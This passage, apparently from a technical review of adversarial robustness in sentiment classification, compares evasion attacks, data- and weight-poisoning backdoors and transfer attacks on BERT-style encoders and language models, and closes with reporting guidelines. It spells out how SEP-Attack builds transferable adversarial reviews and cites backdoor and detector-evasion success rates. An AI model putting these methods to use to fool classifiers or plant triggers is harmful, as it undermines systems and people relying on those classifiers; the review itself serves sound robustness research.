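| SEP-Attack, 2026 | Other classifiers, ten submissions | Limited word replacement | Attack success rate | – | 99.1% |
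| Poisoned data, 2022 | 5% of the training set | One rare word added | Backdoor success rate | 100% | – |
| Poisoned weights (layerwise), 2021 | The pretrained weights | One trigger added | Backdoor success rate | 56.5% | 15.0% |

The two typo attacks differ by 46 points on SST-2, mostly because Charmer can make hundreds of queries per edit. The table shows what each kind of access makes possible, but it can't be used to rank attacks that ran under different limits. The SST-2 column also mixes results from the dataset's two versions.

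The two backdoor rates don't belong in a ranking with the others because they measure how reliably the classifier learned a rule from tampered training, while evasion rates measure how often a search finds a weak point. The two kinds of rate also have different denominators.

The two kinds of attack also require different access. Suppose a shop downloads BERT from a trusted source and fine-tunes it on reviews its own staff labelled. An outsider has almost no chance to plant a trigger, so a backdoor success rate of 100% hardly matters to the shop. A typo attack that works a third of the time matters a great deal, because anyone can post a review. If the shop instead downloaded a finished classifier from a stranger, the backdoor could be the bigger danger.

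### Newer encoders

Newer encoders aren't necessarily harder to attack. In Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark, BGE-M3 did exactly as badly as BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler.

Some evidence on ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, also comes from a different two-label task, detecting AI-written text. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes a ModernBERT classifier trained for this task on original and altered texts. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of human texts, it detected only about 51% of AI-written texts after paraphrasing, and 53% after a mixture of word-level attacks. Paraphrasing may be especially harmful in this task because it changes the style that the detector relies on, so sentiment classifiers could do better.

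### Language models as sentiment classifiers

Researchers now also use AdvGLUE and its successors to test generative language models. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing service, includes 576 AdvGLUE prompts and, for SST-2, has the model label a sentence as positive or negative. AdvGLUE++ adds examples aimed at newer language models, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). The same survey covers PromptBench, which alters the instruction instead of the review. A model's PromptBench score therefore measures its sensitivity to the instruction's wording and can't be compared with its AdvGLUE score.

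*Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to test compressed language models and measures the drop in accuracy:

drop = accuracy on ordinary texts − accuracy on altered texts

Comparing models by the percentage points of accuracy they lose under attack can favour weak models. A model that falls from 95% to 60% loses 35 points, while one that falls from 80% to 50% loses only 30. Yet both lose about 37% of their correct answers, and the first is more accurate before and after the attack.

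Wang and colleagues kept the AdvGLUE test labels private, so anyone who tests a new model locally must use the public development set, which has only 148 SST-2 sentences. A score of 60% on those sentences has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Direct attacks give more detailed results. Guo and colleagues used LBA against three language models, with 50 queries per MR sentence and 200 per Yelp review. They call one model GPT-4o, but the version they list is GPT-4o-mini. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the average share of words changed.

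| Model | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7%, 14.0% | 97.1%, 8.2% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 89.6%, 14.9% | 63.1%, 12.9% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 96.6%, 11.4% | 74.7%, 9.8% |
| "GPT-4o" | 71.7%, 19.8% | 50.7%, 22.3% |

The language models were clearly harder to fool than BERT on Yelp, but on MR only GPT-4o was clearly harder to fool. The attack also had to change more words against GPT-4o, about four in an average MR sentence and 34 in an average Yelp review.

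With that many replacements, GPT-4o's changed answers may often have been correct. Ten volunteers labelled texts that LBA had altered to fool BERT, 50 from IMDB and 50 from MR. They chose the original sentiment 90.6% of the time on IMDB but only 70.4% on MR. People also misread roughly a tenth of ordinary reviews, so most of the IMDB texts seem valid, but a fair number of the MR texts do not. The texts that changed GPT-4o's answers had more replacements and are probably less often valid.

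Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label adversarial texts that had fooled BERT. On IMDB, it labeled 91.9% of them correctly, compared with 93.3% of the original texts. Testing a language model on adversarial texts that fooled another model can therefore make it look almost immune, even though a direct attack might succeed.

### Texts that transfer

SEP-Attack shows that texts made for small classifiers can fool language models if the attacker designs them to transfer. Liu and colleagues prepared each text on four classifiers: ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. For a candidate text x, their program calculates

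δ(x) = w₁m₁(x) + w₂m₂(x) + w₃m₃(x) + w₄m₄(x)

where mₙ is classifier n's probability for the correct label minus its probability for the wrong one, and the weights wₙ say how much each classifier counts. The program replaces words to make δ as low as possible and deliberately goes over its limit on changes. It then restores the words that matter least until the text is back within the limit. It repeats this with several different sets of weights.

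The program chooses among the candidates by swapping a few words in each for close synonyms and averaging δ over these variants. A candidate whose variants also score low is less likely to depend on a quirk of one classifier. The attacker submits the ten best candidates and succeeds if any of them works.

On Yelp, SEP-Attack fooled Llama 3 8B on 65.0% of the reviews it had classified correctly, Mistral 7B on 72.9% and GPT-3.5 on 64.4%, compared with 93.0% for BERT. In a test with 100 reviews, it fooled Google's sentiment service on 75.3%. LBA's texts transferred poorly, possibly because LBA changes as few words as it can and needs to fool only BERT, whereas SEP-Attack lowers the confidence of four classifiers and gets ten attempts.

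Liu and colleagues count every changed label as a success, but some of the new labels may be correct because the attack changed the review's sentiment. Their clean accuracies on MR also look unusually high. Their BERT scored 96.7%, where about 86% is normal, and their convolutional network scored 94.6%. The test sentences may have overlapped with the training data. That wouldn't directly affect the Yelp results, but it is a reason to want a replication.

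### Size, prompts and missing answers

Larger language models often resist attacks better, but not always. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), a gradient-based attack called GCG succeeded almost every time on IMDB against a fine-tuned Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. Size made less difference for the Qwen2.5 models and none on one of the other tasks. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) also found no simple relationship between size and robustness. Among the T5 models tested on SST-2, a mid-sized one with 770 million parameters was the least robust.

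A prompted model's results also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model scored 91% on ordinary SST-2 texts with a basic prompt, and a Gemini model scored 85%. Both scores are below the 93.5% that BERT's makers reported in 2018. Adding one example to the prompt raised Gemini's score to 89%. With the basic prompt, Gemini recognised 99% of the negative texts but only 72% of the positive ones. An attacker would probably find it much easier to change Gemini's answer from "positive" to "negative" than the reverse, and a single success rate would not show this difference.

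Language models may also fail to give a label. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B labelled as few as 37.6% of a set of rewritten messages, while two versions of GPT-4 labelled every one. If a model labels 376 of 1,000 texts and gets 90% of those right, its accuracy is 90% when the tester ignores missing answers and 34% when they count as mistakes. An attack that makes the model stop answering would look harmless if the tester ignored missing answers.

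The named models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. To compare those models fairly with BERT, researchers would need to attack both directly, under the same limits, and have people check the altered texts.

### What to report

A robustness result is hard to compare with others unless the paper includes at least the following:

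- The exact model, its fine-tuning settings and the number of training runs. For a prompted model, this means the version, the full prompt and how the tester counted missing answers.
- The dataset version and split, the number of texts attacked, how the tester chose them, and where the program cut off long reviews.
- What the attacker could see or change: labels, confidence scores, weights or training data.
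- The attack software and its version, the source and number of candidate words, and every similarity threshold, including which encoder computed it and which two texts it compared.
- The maximum share of words changed and the query limit, with success rates at several limits.
- Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rate on the same texts, separately for positive and negative reviews.
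- Average queries and words changed, with a note on whether failed attempts count.
- The share of altered texts in which people still see the original sentiment, next to the same figure for unaltered texts. If filters removed any texts, the paper should give the number removed for each reason.
- For a defence, whether the attacker faced the whole system, whether the two sides shared a synonym list, and what happened after rescaling the confidence scores.
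- For a backdoor, the poisoned share of the whole training set, the number of triggers per text, and the success rate of the same trigger on a clean model.
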